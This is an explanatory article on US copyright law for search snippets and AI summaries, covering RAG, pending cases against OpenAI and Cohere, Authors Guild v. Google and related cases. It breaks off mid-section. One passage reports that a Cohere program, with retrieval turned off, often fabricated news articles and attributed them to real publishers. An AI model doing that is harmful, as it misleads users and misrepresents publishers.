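# Search Snippets, AI Summaries and Copyright Infringement

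## What snippets and AI summaries are, and how a copyright claim is decided

A snippet is a short verbatim extract of a source that a search service shows in response to a query. An AI summary is a condensed version of one or more sources, generated by a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce writing). Both give readers part of what someone else wrote without their having to visit the original, and authors and publishers have sued over both. In 2015, a US federal appeals court held that Google could show snippets from scanned books. The main cases over AI summaries have not yet produced a comparable decision.

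Copyright protects expression, which means the original wording, selection and arrangement of a work and, in fiction, its developed plot and characters. Anyone may use facts and ideas. In a dispute over a snippet or summary, a court therefore asks whether the service copied protected expression and, if it did, whether the law excuses the copying. The main excuse in US law is fair use, a defence that courts decide by weighing four factors.

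### The kinds of output

Search snippets and stored copies of web pages are both designed to show users the source's exact words. Google Books, the best-known example of snippets, searches the full text of scanned books and shows a few lines around the search term. A stored copy contains the whole page as the search service's crawler found it, and the service can show all of it, as Google did for years through a link marked "Cached".

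AI summaries differ mainly in where the model gets its material. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when the user submits a query and passes them to the model with the question. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), gives an example with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. When a user asks which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys, Claude generates several search queries, the system sends them to a search engine and retrieves the full text of the top results, and Claude writes its answer with those articles as added context. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its ordinary search results, also draw on web pages. Moran, in *"New Discoveries" at too High a Cost*, describes them as "the start, and often the endpoint," of a search.

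A model can also summarise a book without fetching any text, using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. ChatGPT can summarise a famous novel in detail, but models are less reliable on obscure articles. The law firm Loeb & Loeb reports in *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) that when a user turned RAG off and asked a program from the AI company Cohere for a specific news article, the program often fabricated one and attached the publisher's name to it.

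Finally, a user may upload a document and ask for a summary, a use that AI companies advertise. The user, rather than the company, chooses the source and supplies the copy.

### Where the copying happens

Each of these outputs depends on a series of copies. For web pages, the copying starts with crawling, when software visits pages and downloads them. The Copyright Office points out that a developer who assembles a training set this way copies each work several times, when downloading it, moving it between storage systems, converting its format, and putting it in a filtered subset. The copying has still occurred even if the developer later deletes the files.

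A search engine then builds an index, while an AI developer trains a model. For Google Books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*, Google kept digital copies of whole books on its servers and backup tapes and created an electronic index from them. To train a model, the developer copies the dataset to fast storage and runs the works through the model in batches, and the training software gradually adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions come closer to the text. Whether the finished weights contain copies is disputed. Google told the Copyright Office that the model itself holds no copy of the training data. The Office believes that if a model can produce a close copy of a work that the prompt did not contain, the work must exist in some form in the weights.

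Retrieval involves further copying at the time of the query. Some developers fill a database in advance; the original RAG system used a download of Wikipedia cut into 100-word chunks. Other systems fetch pages live from a search engine or a website. A live copy may last only moments, which can matter because US law recognises a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found no such copy where a buffer held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. Chat systems may have trouble relying on that rule, since many keep a conversation history that can include the retrieved text.

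The last stage is the text on the user's screen. Disputes over snippets and summaries are about this stage and the retrieval that feeds it. Crawling and training are relevant to these disputes only to the extent that they explain what the user reads.

The stages are worth keeping apart because a company can win on one and lose on another. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, pleaded training and outputs as separate claims against OpenAI. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, from the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, notes that two June 2025 rulings on AI and books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, involved no allegedly infringing outputs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October 2026 to file a brief in the newspaper's suit against OpenAI. The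 foundation argued that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

### The order of a court's questions

A plaintiff must first show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. To establish copying, courts in New York, where many of the AI cases are pending, require both actual copying and substantial similarity. *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*, in the Syracuse Law Review, describes this test.

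Actual copying means that the defendant worked from the plaintiff's text rather than arriving at similar words independently. If a RAG system fetched the page, copying is hard to dispute. It can be harder to prove when a model summarizes a novel from training alone, since the plot might have come from reviews and encyclopedia entries.

The test for substantial similarity is whether the output took enough protected expression to infringe. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the consolidated suits against OpenAI in New York, has used the "more discerning observer" test, under which jurors set aside the unprotected parts of a work before they compare the rest. Copying at an earlier stage, such as training, does not settle this question. In an earlier suit, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors argued that they did not need to show similarity because OpenAI had copied their whole books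 for training. The judge in that suit dismissed the claim. As Bloomberg Government's *Sarah Silverman Ruling Shows ChatGPT Results, Not Inputs, Are Key* explains, the claim was about ChatGPT's outputs, so the authors had to compare their books with those outputs.

The court also has to know which exclusive right the defendant's act affects. Three matter most here:

- Reproduction. This right reaches non-literal copies with significant variations, so long as they are substantially similar to the original.
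- Derivative works. The Copyright Act's definition names abridgments and condensations, which is why a summary in new words can fall under it. Calling a summary a derivative work does not get a plaintiff around the similarity test, however.
- Public display, which covers showing a work, or part of it, to the public on a screen.

The argument can depend on which right is at issue. Ziff Davis brought a claim against OpenAI under a separate law on removing copyright notices, which requires distribution. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's outputs were at most public displays of Ziff Davis's articles, so it had not "distributed" them. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, let the claim proceed, partly because Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of the output to the user.

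Fair use is the last step in the analysis. It is a defence that the defendant must prove, and it is needed only if the plaintiff has proved infringement. A summary that copies no protected expression does not need the defence, however much traffic the publisher loses.

### The four fair use factors

Congress listed four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act. In plain words, following the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use*, they are:

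1. What is the use for? A use that adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, counts as transformative and stands a better chance. Commercial uses stand a worse one, though many still qualify.
2. What kind of work is it? Copying from a novel is harder to justify than copying from a news item or a technical article, and copying from unpublished work is harder again.
3. How much did the defendant take? Both quantity and importance count. Some courts have excused the copying of an entire work, while others have refused to excuse a small extract that was the "heart" of it.
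4. What does the use do to the market? Courts look at sales the original has already lost, and at the harm that would follow if everyone did the same. Harm from people using the copy in place of the original is market substitution.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, and no set number of words or percentage of a work is safe to copy. They also assess each use of a work separately. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided a case over Andy Warhol's screenprint of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court considered only the Warhol Foundation's licensing of the print to a magazine decades after Warhol made it, and found that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph. The Copyright Office applies the same reasoning to AI, so copying an article for training and copying it for RAG need separate analysis, even if the same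 company does both.

### How much a ruling decides

A defendant can file a motion to dismiss near the start of a case, before either side has had to prove anything. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks only whether the claim is plausible. If the facts support two plausible readings, the judge does not choose between them. Denying the motion only lets the lawsuit continue, but news reports often say that the court "rejected" an AI company's copyright defence.

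The standard is easy to meet in practice. Ziff Davis said it had prompted ChatGPT to produce copies of its articles. OpenAI objected that only the publisher's own lawyers or experts had obtained them. Stein found it enough that ChatGPT could produce such copies, since this made it plausible that other people had received them too. Evidence is needed to establish how often that happened.

The leading ruling on summaries of novels is one of these early rulings. In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the claims of George R.R. Martin and other authors over ChatGPT's outputs. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), it was enough that the authors had alleged "some outputs that a reasonable jury could find are substantially similar" to their books. The judge did not decide whether those summaries infringe, and he expressly took no view on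 fair use.

Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have exchanged evidence. The judge decides a claim without trial if the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute, and can rule on fair use as well as infringement. The 2015 Google Books decision upheld such a ruling, which is one reason it carries much more weight than any decision so far on AI summaries.

A judge may decide only part of a case before trial. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on memos that contractors had written using Westlaw headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors place above court opinions. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely denied Thomson Reuters's motions for summary judgment. He revisited the question in 2025 and, the ABA Journal reported, found infringement of 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes, about a tenth, and left the rest for trial. For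 those 2,243, he concluded that the memo questions were so close to the headnotes, and so far from the underlying opinions, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. He also rejected ROSS's fair use defence.

The Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' win on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) considered originality and then fair use, the usual order, and found the undisputed evidence sufficient on both. But ROSS's tool returned passages from court opinions without generating new text, so the decision bears only indirectly on AI summaries.

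More direct rulings may come soon. OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the book cases on 4 September, and the authors filed their own motion the next day. Rijo reports that the parties in the New York Times's case were awaiting a decision in early November. Summary judgment motions in the publishers' suit against Cohere are due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026).

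### The belief that only near-verbatim copying infringes

Cohere argued in court that many of its AI summaries copied nothing protected because its model "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). Many people similarly assume that an AI summary is safe so long as it does not repeat its source more or less word for word. Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim against Cohere go ahead, but her decision is weak evidence against that assumption because some of the outputs in the case allegedly copied entire paragraphs, as the law firm Miller Johnson (2025) notes.

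The belief merges the question of whether the service took protected expression with the question of whether fair use excuses the taking. Close wording is strong evidence of taking, but a summary can take protected expression without it. Judge Stein thought a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it was "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". Fair use may excuse even exact copying, as it did for Google's word-for-word snippets.

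The belief has more support when the source is news. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, another of the consolidated cases, Judge Stein held that ChatGPT's summaries of articles were not substantially similar to the originals because they restated unprotected material and differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

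## Why Google's book snippets were held to be fair use

Unlike reworded summaries, snippets use the author's own words, so the dispute over Google's snippets was almost entirely about whether fair use excused the copying. In his 2013 ruling, Judge Denny Chin assumed that the plaintiffs could show infringement, since Google had reproduced their books, given libraries digital copies and displayed parts of the text to the public, all without permission. He ruled for Google on fair use, and the Second Circuit affirmed his ruling on 16 October 2015 in *Authors Guild v. Google*. The Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case, includes both opinions in its appendix.

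The authors were in effect disputing the meaning of "transformative use" before Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the appeals court's opinion. The library association ARL points out that he had coined the phrase in a 1990 law review article.

### How the dispute arose

Google began scanning books in 2004 under agreements with large research libraries such as Michigan, Harvard and Oxford. By 2015 it had scanned more than 20 million, most of them non-fiction and out of print. The Authors Guild said at least four million were still in copyright. A user who searches the resulting index sees which books contain the term, how many times it appears in each and, usually, a few snippets.

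The Authors Guild and individual authors sued Google in September 2005. The courts later held that the Guild could not sue on its members' behalf, which left three authors as plaintiffs: Jim Bouton (*Ball Four*), Betty Miles (*The Trouble with Thirteen*) and Joseph Goulden (*The Superlawyers*).

The two sides agreed to settle in 2008. The settlement would have let Google sell access to whole books, with 63 per cent of the revenue going to rights holders, and required it to pay at least $45 million for books it had already scanned. Judge Chin rejected a revised version in 2011 because it "would simply go too far". The lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, but the settlement would have let Google exploit entire books whose owners had never agreed. Google went on to defend a much smaller service in court, one for which it paid the authors nothing.

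Before hearing the appeal, the Second Circuit decided a closely related case about HathiTrust, a digital library that universities set up to pool the scans Google had made for them. According to the court's opinion, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the public could search more than ten million works, but the results gave only page numbers and the number of times the term appeared on each page. The court held that this was fair use. It also approved giving full texts to people who could not read print, although it did not consider that use transformative, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. *Google Books Round 86* (2014), a digest of the ruling on the legal blog The Laboratorium, said the court "does not think this is a hard case".

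So Leval already had an answer to whether search was fair use. Google's case was new in that Google showed users some of the text and was a business.

### The limits built into snippet view

Much of Leval's opinion depends on details of the software, as it stood in 2015:

- Google divided each page into eight fixed horizontal strips, and a snippet was one strip. In a book with 24 lines to the page, that meant three lines. The strips did not move to centre on the search term.
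- A search for a term within a book brought up at most three snippets, with no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, or running it from another computer, produced the same three.
- Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- It turned snippets off for books where a single one might be all the reader needed, such as dictionaries, cookbooks and collections of short poems.
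- Rights holders could have a book removed from snippet view by filling in an online form.

The obvious way around these limits is to keep searching for different words. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired researchers to try this on the plaintiffs' own books. After weeks of work, the researchers had recovered less than 16 per cent of any book's text, mostly in scattered fragments.

The authors argued that Google had made 78 per cent of a book available, because the strips and pages it withheld came to about 22 per cent. Leval accepted the arithmetic but thought the figure a poor measure of how much a person could actually read. Searching for a term that runs through a ten-page discussion, for example, yields three strips from three different pages, and they may start or stop in the middle of a sentence. Chin had also pointed out that a user would already need a copy of the book to put the fragments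 into a coherent order.

### Factor one: the purpose of the copying

Leval had "no difficulty" finding that copying books to make them searchable was highly transformative. He drew on *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court's 1994 decision about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". Under *Campbell*, courts consider why the borrower needed this particular work. A parody has to imitate its target to make its point, while a satire about something else could often do without the borrowed material, so it needs a better justification.

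In Leval's view, Google had a reason of this kind because it copied the books to provide information about them. Its search identified which of millions of books used a term, and its "ngrams" tool charted how often a word or phrase had appeared in print over the centuries, information that nobody could have gathered by reading.

Leval used the word "transformative" with care, calling it a "suggestive symbol for a complex thought", because the Copyright Act also uses "transformed" in defining derivative works, which belong to the author. A film adaptation changes a novel enormously but still presents its expressive content in another form, whereas a search result gives the user information about the book. Leval gave this difference more weight than the amount of change.

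Showing text was harder to justify, since a snippet does present a little of the book's expression. Leval's answer was that a bare count often fails to tell searchers what they want to know. He imagined someone looking for books on Einstein's theories who finds one with 39 mentions of "Einstein". If the snippets reveal that Einstein is the author's cat, the searcher can skip the book. If they show a discussion of his physics, the searcher knows to get hold of it. A few surrounding words therefore made the search more useful for its original purpose. (Chin had likewise compared snippets to the thumbnail pictures in image search.)

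Leval qualified this finding by saying that snippets would favour Google under the first factor unless their text competed with the books, a question he left to factors three and four.

The plaintiffs' main legal objection was that Google had added nothing. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court described altering a work with "new expression, meaning, or message", and a verbatim snippet has none. But the same passage mentions a "further purpose or different character", and Judge Leval emphasized those words, which is a natural reading. The Supreme Court's later *Warhol* decision gives his emphasis some support. Warhol's print had plenty of new expression, but his foundation still lost on the first factor because of what it used the print for. This shows that new expression is not always enough, but not that a copier can do without it.

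#### The objection that Google did it for money

The first factor also considers whether a use is commercial, and the statute's wording on this point favored the authors. In its reply brief on appeal, the Authors Guild (2014) objected to letting Google copy and display millions of books "for profit, without having to pay authors a dime". It could also cite the Supreme Court's statement in its 1984 *Sony* decision that every commercial use is presumptively unfair.

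Google's income from the project was indirect. The company showed no advertisements on the pages that contained snippets and took no payment when a user followed a link to buy a book. The authors replied that many search results pages carried advertisements, and that the scans strengthened a search business with $36.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2011.

Leval accepted that Google wanted to make money but did not think this changed the outcome. Courts had recognised since *Sony* that its statement about commercial use was "enormously overstated". The standard examples of fair use, such as newspapers, book reviews, histories and parodies, are nearly all commercial. Under *Campbell*, profit counts for less as the transformative purpose gets stronger. Google's profit motive would have counted for more if its transformative purpose had been weak or if the snippets had competed with the books.

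### Factor two: the kind of book

Chin had counted it in Google's favour that most of the scanned books were non-fiction, but Leval did not. He treated the three plaintiffs' books as factual, though he said his view would be the same if they were novels. Copyright protects how a factual author writes, but not the facts themselves. Leval pointed out that news reports are factual, yet nobody could seriously argue that others may therefore copy and redistribute them.

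He found that the second factor favoured Google only indirectly. Comparing the purpose of a copy with that of the original requires looking at the original, and Google's service supplied information about the books without providing a meaningful substitute for their protected expression. The authors complained that this repeated the first factor, because the court was considering Google's objective instead of the nature of the work. The criticism is fair, but the second factor made little difference.

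### Factor three: how much Google copied and how much it showed

Google copied each book in full, which Chin thought weighed slightly against fair use. Leval, following *HathiTrust*, thought that search justified the copying. A complete copy was "literally necessary" because an index of only part of a book cannot reliably show whether a term appears in the whole.

*HathiTrust* could not settle whether displaying text was fair use, because the search in that case showed none. For snippets, Leval considered how much text Google made accessible to the public rather than how much it had copied. He reasoned that the third factor, the amount used, bears on the fourth, market harm, because a larger or more important extract is more likely to compete with the original. A full scan that stays on Google's servers gives readers nothing to use in place of the book.

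The order of the words also mattered. Leval observed that a service could reveal every word of a book in alphabetical order and still be of little use as a replacement. The researchers obtained less than their total of almost 16 per cent suggests, because the fragments conveyed so little of the books' meaning.

The authors called this a new rule. They said Section 107 refers to the portion "used", and Google had used entire books, both to improve its search engine and to show snippets. They also objected that the court never checked whether a snippet might expose the most important part of a book. The second objection has some merit. In 1985 the Supreme Court had refused to excuse the copying of about 300 words because they were the "heart" of the book, and Leval did not check the three plaintiffs' books for similar passages.

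Judge Leval contrasted Google's snippets with telephone ringtones. A ringtone is also a short extract, but sellers choose the best-loved part of the song, and the customer pays for what Leval called a "mini-performance" of it. Google's snippets appeared wherever the search term fell on a page, so users were unlikely to see the heart of a book. However, someone who already knew a key phrase could presumably search for it and see the lines around it.

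### Factor four: lost sales and the reader who needs one fact

The search function was again the easy part. Learning that a word appears on page 40 is no replacement for reading the book.

Leval reasoned that hardly anyone would piece together snippets to avoid buying a book, because it would take a great deal of labour to assemble a random assortment of fragments and books are fairly cheap. He accepted that snippets could still cause "some loss of sales", either directly or because libraries saw less demand and bought fewer copies. But even a certainty of losing some sales did not defeat fair use unless the effect on the work's market or value was meaningful or significant.

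He then argued that most of those lost sales would not involve copyright. In his example, a student writing about Franklin D. Roosevelt needs to know when Roosevelt caught polio. The student searches Google Books for "Roosevelt polio" and finds a snippet from Richard Thayer Goldberg's 1981 book about Roosevelt that gives the year as 1921. The student no longer needs the book, so Goldberg may have lost a sale.

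Goldberg had no copyright in the date, however. Leval said that Google could have taken the year from his book and told the student without infringing. This is the part of the opinion closest to what an AI summary does. Google had instead shown the date inside three lines of Goldberg's prose, but the student did not need the prose, and including it did not turn the taking of an uncopyrighted fact into an infringement. On this reasoning, copyright does not exist to protect authors from losing sales to readers who only wanted a fact.

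The rule depends on why the reader stopped looking. If a reader wanted Goldberg's account of the illness and was satisfied by the part shown in a snippet, that loss would matter under copyright law. Leval thought this would be rare because each snippet was so short and several of them fitted together so badly, but he did not rule it out.

The authors objected to the example on two grounds. They said the statute requires courts to consider the effect on the market for the work and makes no exception for customers who only wanted the facts. They also said the court was guessing. Google had to prove its defence and presumably knew how many people clicked through to buy a book after seeing snippets, yet it had never produced the figures.

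The complaint about evidence is the stronger of the two. Chin had found that Google Books improved sales by helping readers discover books and linking to shops. Leval did not adopt that finding. He based his conclusion on how snippet view worked, without sales data. But the authors had a chance to contest the facts, and when Chin pressed their lawyer to name a factual dispute that would prevent summary judgment, the lawyer could not.

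### Lost licence fees and derivative rights

The authors also argued that, even if nobody read snippets instead of buying books, Google had deprived them of income by taking the books for free when it could have paid for a licence to scan and search them. They further claimed that search and snippet services were derivative works, which only they could authorise.

The plaintiffs could point to real markets. The Copyright Clearance Center sold licences for digital uses. Publishers let Google show parts of their books through its separate Partner Program, and let Amazon do so through Search Inside the Book. Google had also agreed to pay under the failed settlement.

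Leval replied that these licences let people read substantial portions of a book, which would probably infringe without permission. Google's search instead gave out limited information about a book, and an author has no exclusive right to supply that. Translations, films and audiobooks are derivative works because they carry the author's expression into a new form. A report of which words a book contains, with a few lines for context, does not carry over that expression to any substantial degree.

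If unpaid licence fees were enough to show market harm, the fourth factor would go against almost every defendant who claims fair use, because nearly all of them could have offered to pay. The court had dealt with this problem in *HathiTrust*, where it said the copyright holder must show harm that arises "because the secondary use serves as a substitute for the original work" (quoted in Tushnet, 2014).

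The authors disagreed. They thought the size of the licensed excerpts didn't matter, since Google had made several complete copies of each book without buying any of them. Their argument works only if the hidden copy counts as a harm in itself. Leval was unlikely to accept that, because he had already decided under the third factor that the public display was what mattered.

### Hackers and libraries

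Leval was more receptive to the authors' argument about security. If hackers stole Google's scans and put them online, the books could lose most of their value. He agreed that a copier who carelessly exposed authors to this risk might lose the defence, even if the copying was otherwise fair.

The evidence did not support the authors' fear that the scans would be stolen. Google kept the scans on computers closed to the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The authors' own security expert praised the system, and the authors could not identify any thefts. Their best evidence was a 2012 regulatory filing in which Google warned investors that its security might fail. Judge Leval read this as the ordinary caution of a public company.

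The authors also objected to the copies Google had given to libraries, which had downloaded at least 2.7 million. They argued that Google had traded copies of their books for access to the libraries' shelves. They cited a case in which the Sixth Circuit ruled against a commercial copyshop, holding that a business cannot rely on its customers' right to make copies for themselves.

But Leval noted that each library could download only the books it had supplied, and had agreed to follow copyright law in using them. He reasoned that because a library could lawfully have scanned those books itself to provide the same kind of search, it could also lawfully hire Google to scan them. He considered the harm from a library misusing its copies speculative, and if it happened, the authors could sue the library, and Google too if Google had encouraged the misuse.

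### The Supreme Court declines the case

The Authors Guild petitioned the Supreme Court on 31 December 2015. It mainly argued that the federal appeals courts disagreed about transformative use, with the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits accepting a new purpose as sufficient and the Third, Sixth and Eleventh requiring new creative content. Groups of authors and publishers filed briefs, including one from Malcolm Gladwell and other writers. Google's *Brief in Opposition* (2016) denied that the courts disagreed.

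The courts did use different language, but the facts of the cases explain much of the difference. In the Sixth Circuit's case, a copyshop had sold students long excerpts, including 95 pages of a 316-page book. The Eleventh Circuit's case concerned a university that put book excerpts online for students, and the Third Circuit's concerned two-minute film previews. In all three, the audience received a continuous piece of the work, which Google had designed snippet view to prevent. Those courts might well have treated Google's service more favorably than the authors expected.

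SCOTUSblog's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2016) records that on 18 April 2016 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part. In *Supreme Court Declines to Review Fair Use Finding* (2016), the Authors Guild said the decision left in place an "unprecedented expansion of the fair use doctrine" and noted that only seven justices had voted on the petition.

When the Supreme Court declines to review a case, that does not mean it agrees with the lower court's decision. Leval's opinion binds the federal trial courts in the Second Circuit, including those in New York. Judges elsewhere may choose whether to follow it.

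### The conditions on the holding

Leval repeatedly limited his decision to Google's service as it then operated. He found that snippet view did not compete with the books "at least as presently structured by Google", and his security finding applied "at this time and on the record before us". He also described several changes that could lead to a different result.

The text shown on the screen matters most. The more of a book searchers can see, and the more control they have over which part they see, the more likely they are to use the service instead of buying the book. Leval said that it would have raised "a very different question" if the researchers could have recovered 16 per cent of a book as one coherent block. He also said that the authors' claim to a derivative right "would be strong" if Google had opened its digitised books to the public.

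Leval said expressly that copying for a valuable, transformative purpose can still harm the original if it reveals enough of the work to compete with it, so a good purpose would not excuse a service that revealed that much. Keeping extracts short is not always enough either. Google's were acceptable because they helped people decide whether they wanted the book, and someone who copied short extracts for an unrelated reason would need another justification.

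Leval mentioned the opt-out form when he described the service but not when he analyzed the four factors, so the opinion does not establish that offering an opt-out makes copying fair. He also did not require the service to be non-profit or the books to be factual.

Courts citing the two decisions still mention the limits on how much text was displayed. A 2026 Tenth Circuit opinion, quoted on Go Syfert's citation-tracking page *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, relied on *HathiTrust* in discussing market substitution. The court described the library search as highly transformative and added that the search generally did not reproduce the books' text for the searcher.

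## Where courts drew the line for thumbnails, news excerpts and video clips

Google Books was one of several services that copied other people's work to make it searchable. Between 2003 and 2018, US trial and appeals courts also considered whether fair use covered thumbnails in image search, excerpts from news stories and clips of television programmes. The companies were all commercial, copied automatically and added no commentary to what they showed. Two image search engines won, but a press-monitoring company and a television-monitoring company lost.

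### Thumbnails as pointers

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used the pictures to draw visitors to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. Arriba Soft ran a search engine that displayed results as small pictures instead of text. Its crawler downloaded full-size images from the web, made smaller, low-resolution copies called thumbnails, and deleted the full-size downloads. In January 1999 it copied 35 of Kelly's photographs.

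In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation*, Kelly argued that Arriba's use of his photographs could not be transformative because Arriba had copied them exactly and added nothing. Judge Nelson (2003) rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Kelly made his photographs for people to look at, whereas Arriba's thumbnails helped people find images and the sites that held them. Copying a music CD into MP3 files is not transformative, because people listen to both for the same reason.

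Nelson also considered what users could do with the copies, whatever Arriba intended. In an earlier New York case, a company relayed radio broadcasts over telephone lines so that advertisers could check that their commercials had aired. The company lost, and Nelson pointed out that nothing had stopped its subscribers from listening for entertainment. Arriba's thumbnails, by contrast, blurred when enlarged, so they were of little use as pictures.

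Low resolution therefore protected Kelly much as the fixed strips and withheld pages later protected authors in Google Books. It also explains why Arriba could show each whole photograph. Part of a picture is hard to recognise, so the court thought it reasonable to copy all of it and treated the third factor as neutral. On market harm, the court reasoned that thumbnails would lead users to Kelly's site, because they had to go there for a usable image.

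Arriba had also displayed the full-size photographs in its own windows when users clicked on a thumbnail. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether that was fair use, because neither side had asked the trial judge to rule on it.

Four years later, Perfect 10 brought the same court a harder case. The company sold subscriptions to pictures of nude models, and it had licensed another firm to sell reduced-size versions for mobile phones. Other websites had republished its pictures without permission, and Google Image Search showed thumbnails from those sites. The thumbnails could therefore compete with the phone versions, and they led users to pirated copies instead of to Perfect 10. Google also placed advertisements on some of the pirate sites. The trial judge ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails while the lawsuit continued.

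The Ninth Circuit lifted that part of the order. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), Judge Ikuta wrote that a search engine turns an image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information". She thought this might be even more transformative than a parody, which usually entertains people as the original does. The trial judge had not found that anyone had saved a thumbnail to a phone, so the harm to the market for phone downloads "remains hypothetical". Google's advertising programme had brought in $630 million, 46 per cent of the company's revenue, but that total did not show how much came from sites with infringing pictures.

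In *Kelly*, the court stressed that thumbnails sent people to the photographer's website. Google won against Perfect 10 even though its thumbnails often sent people to other sites, so a thumbnail can apparently count as a pointer without bringing the copyright owner any visitors. But the court ruled at a preliminary stage and held only that Google was "likely to succeed". A company that could prove its customers were saving free thumbnails instead of buying small pictures would have a better argument than Perfect 10 had.

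### Why a few hundred words can be too many

A search engine has to show a whole photograph for people to recognise it, but it can show just a sentence or two of an article. So with text, a court can consider which part the copier chose. In the leading case, *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the court held that copying about 300 words was too much because they were the heart of a book.

According to the Supreme Court, *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000, half of it in advance, to print a 7,500-word excerpt from former President Gerald Ford's memoirs about a week before the book went on sale. The excerpt covered Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. Someone then gave the unpublished manuscript to *The Nation*, a rival magazine, which rushed out its own article, and *Time* cancelled its agreement. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Harper & Row Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises* gives the article's length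 as 2,250 words, at least 300 to 400 of them quoted directly from the manuscript.

The Court considered the importance of the quoted passages and whether the magazine stood to profit without paying "the customary price", which *Time*'s contract showed.

*Harper & Row, Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) does not set a 300-word limit, and its facts were unusually bad for the copier. Justice O'Connor stressed that the manuscript was unpublished and that an editor at *The Nation* had worked from a "purloined" copy to scoop *Time*. Search engines mostly show text that a publisher has already put online, but the idea that a short extract can be the part people would have paid for still applies to them.

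### News excerpts that replaced the article

Meltwater sold a press-monitoring service to businesses, non-profit organisations and government agencies for thousands of dollars a year. Its crawlers scanned about 162,000 news sites every day. Subscribers chose keywords, and most received an email each weekday with the matching stories. For each story, Meltwater normally supplied:

- the headline, with a link to the article
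- up to 300 characters from the opening, which journalists call the lede
- about 140 characters around one of the subscriber's keywords.

The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative, sued Meltwater in 2012 over 33 of its articles. Meltwater did not dispute that it had copied protected expression. Its main defence was fair use, arguing that it worked like a search engine and pointed subscribers to the news. Judge Denise Cote of the federal trial court in Manhattan rejected that defence on summary judgment in *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013).

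Meltwater's excerpts were short, but many of the articles were too. The 33 stories averaged 504 words, and Meltwater took between 4.5 and 61 per cent of each one's text. The shortest was a four-sentence item about doping rules in modern pentathlon. Subscribers received its first sentence and all but three words of its second.

Cote was also troubled by which text Meltwater chose. It always took the lede, which AP's standards editor testified is "meant to convey the heart of the story". Google Books, by contrast, showed whichever lines contained the search term. Meltwater objected that some ledes were teasers, including one about two boys who would find a note from Santa instead of the video games they wanted. Cote thought these teasers showed how much skill went into writing ledes.

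#### Did readers go on to the articles?

A service that points to news should send at least some readers to it. Meltwater's subscribers clicked the links to the 33 articles about 0.08 per cent of the time, and nobody clicked through to 26 of them. A British tribunal had found a rate of 0.5 per cent for certain UK news sources. Newspapers supporting AP cited a press article that gave the rate for Google News as 56 per cent.

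The contrast with Google News is less reliable than it looks, because Cote cited the 56 per cent in a footnote as the newspapers' figure, without finding that it was correct. The percentages may also measure different things. One Meltwater report could list hundreds of stories, so a subscriber who opened two of them would still produce a very low rate per link. Cote accepted that a rate for each report might be more informative.

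But Meltwater had to prove its defence, and it had refused AP's repeated requests for fuller data. One of its employees had also undermined its argument by recommending that customers be told an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article".

Meltwater could not show that it needed to use so much text. AP offered evidence that Google News Alerts, which email people about new stories on a topic, were on average about half as long as Meltwater's excerpts and did not systematically include the lede. Meltwater itself supplied only headlines in Canada and much shorter excerpts in the United Kingdom.

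#### AP already sold excerpts

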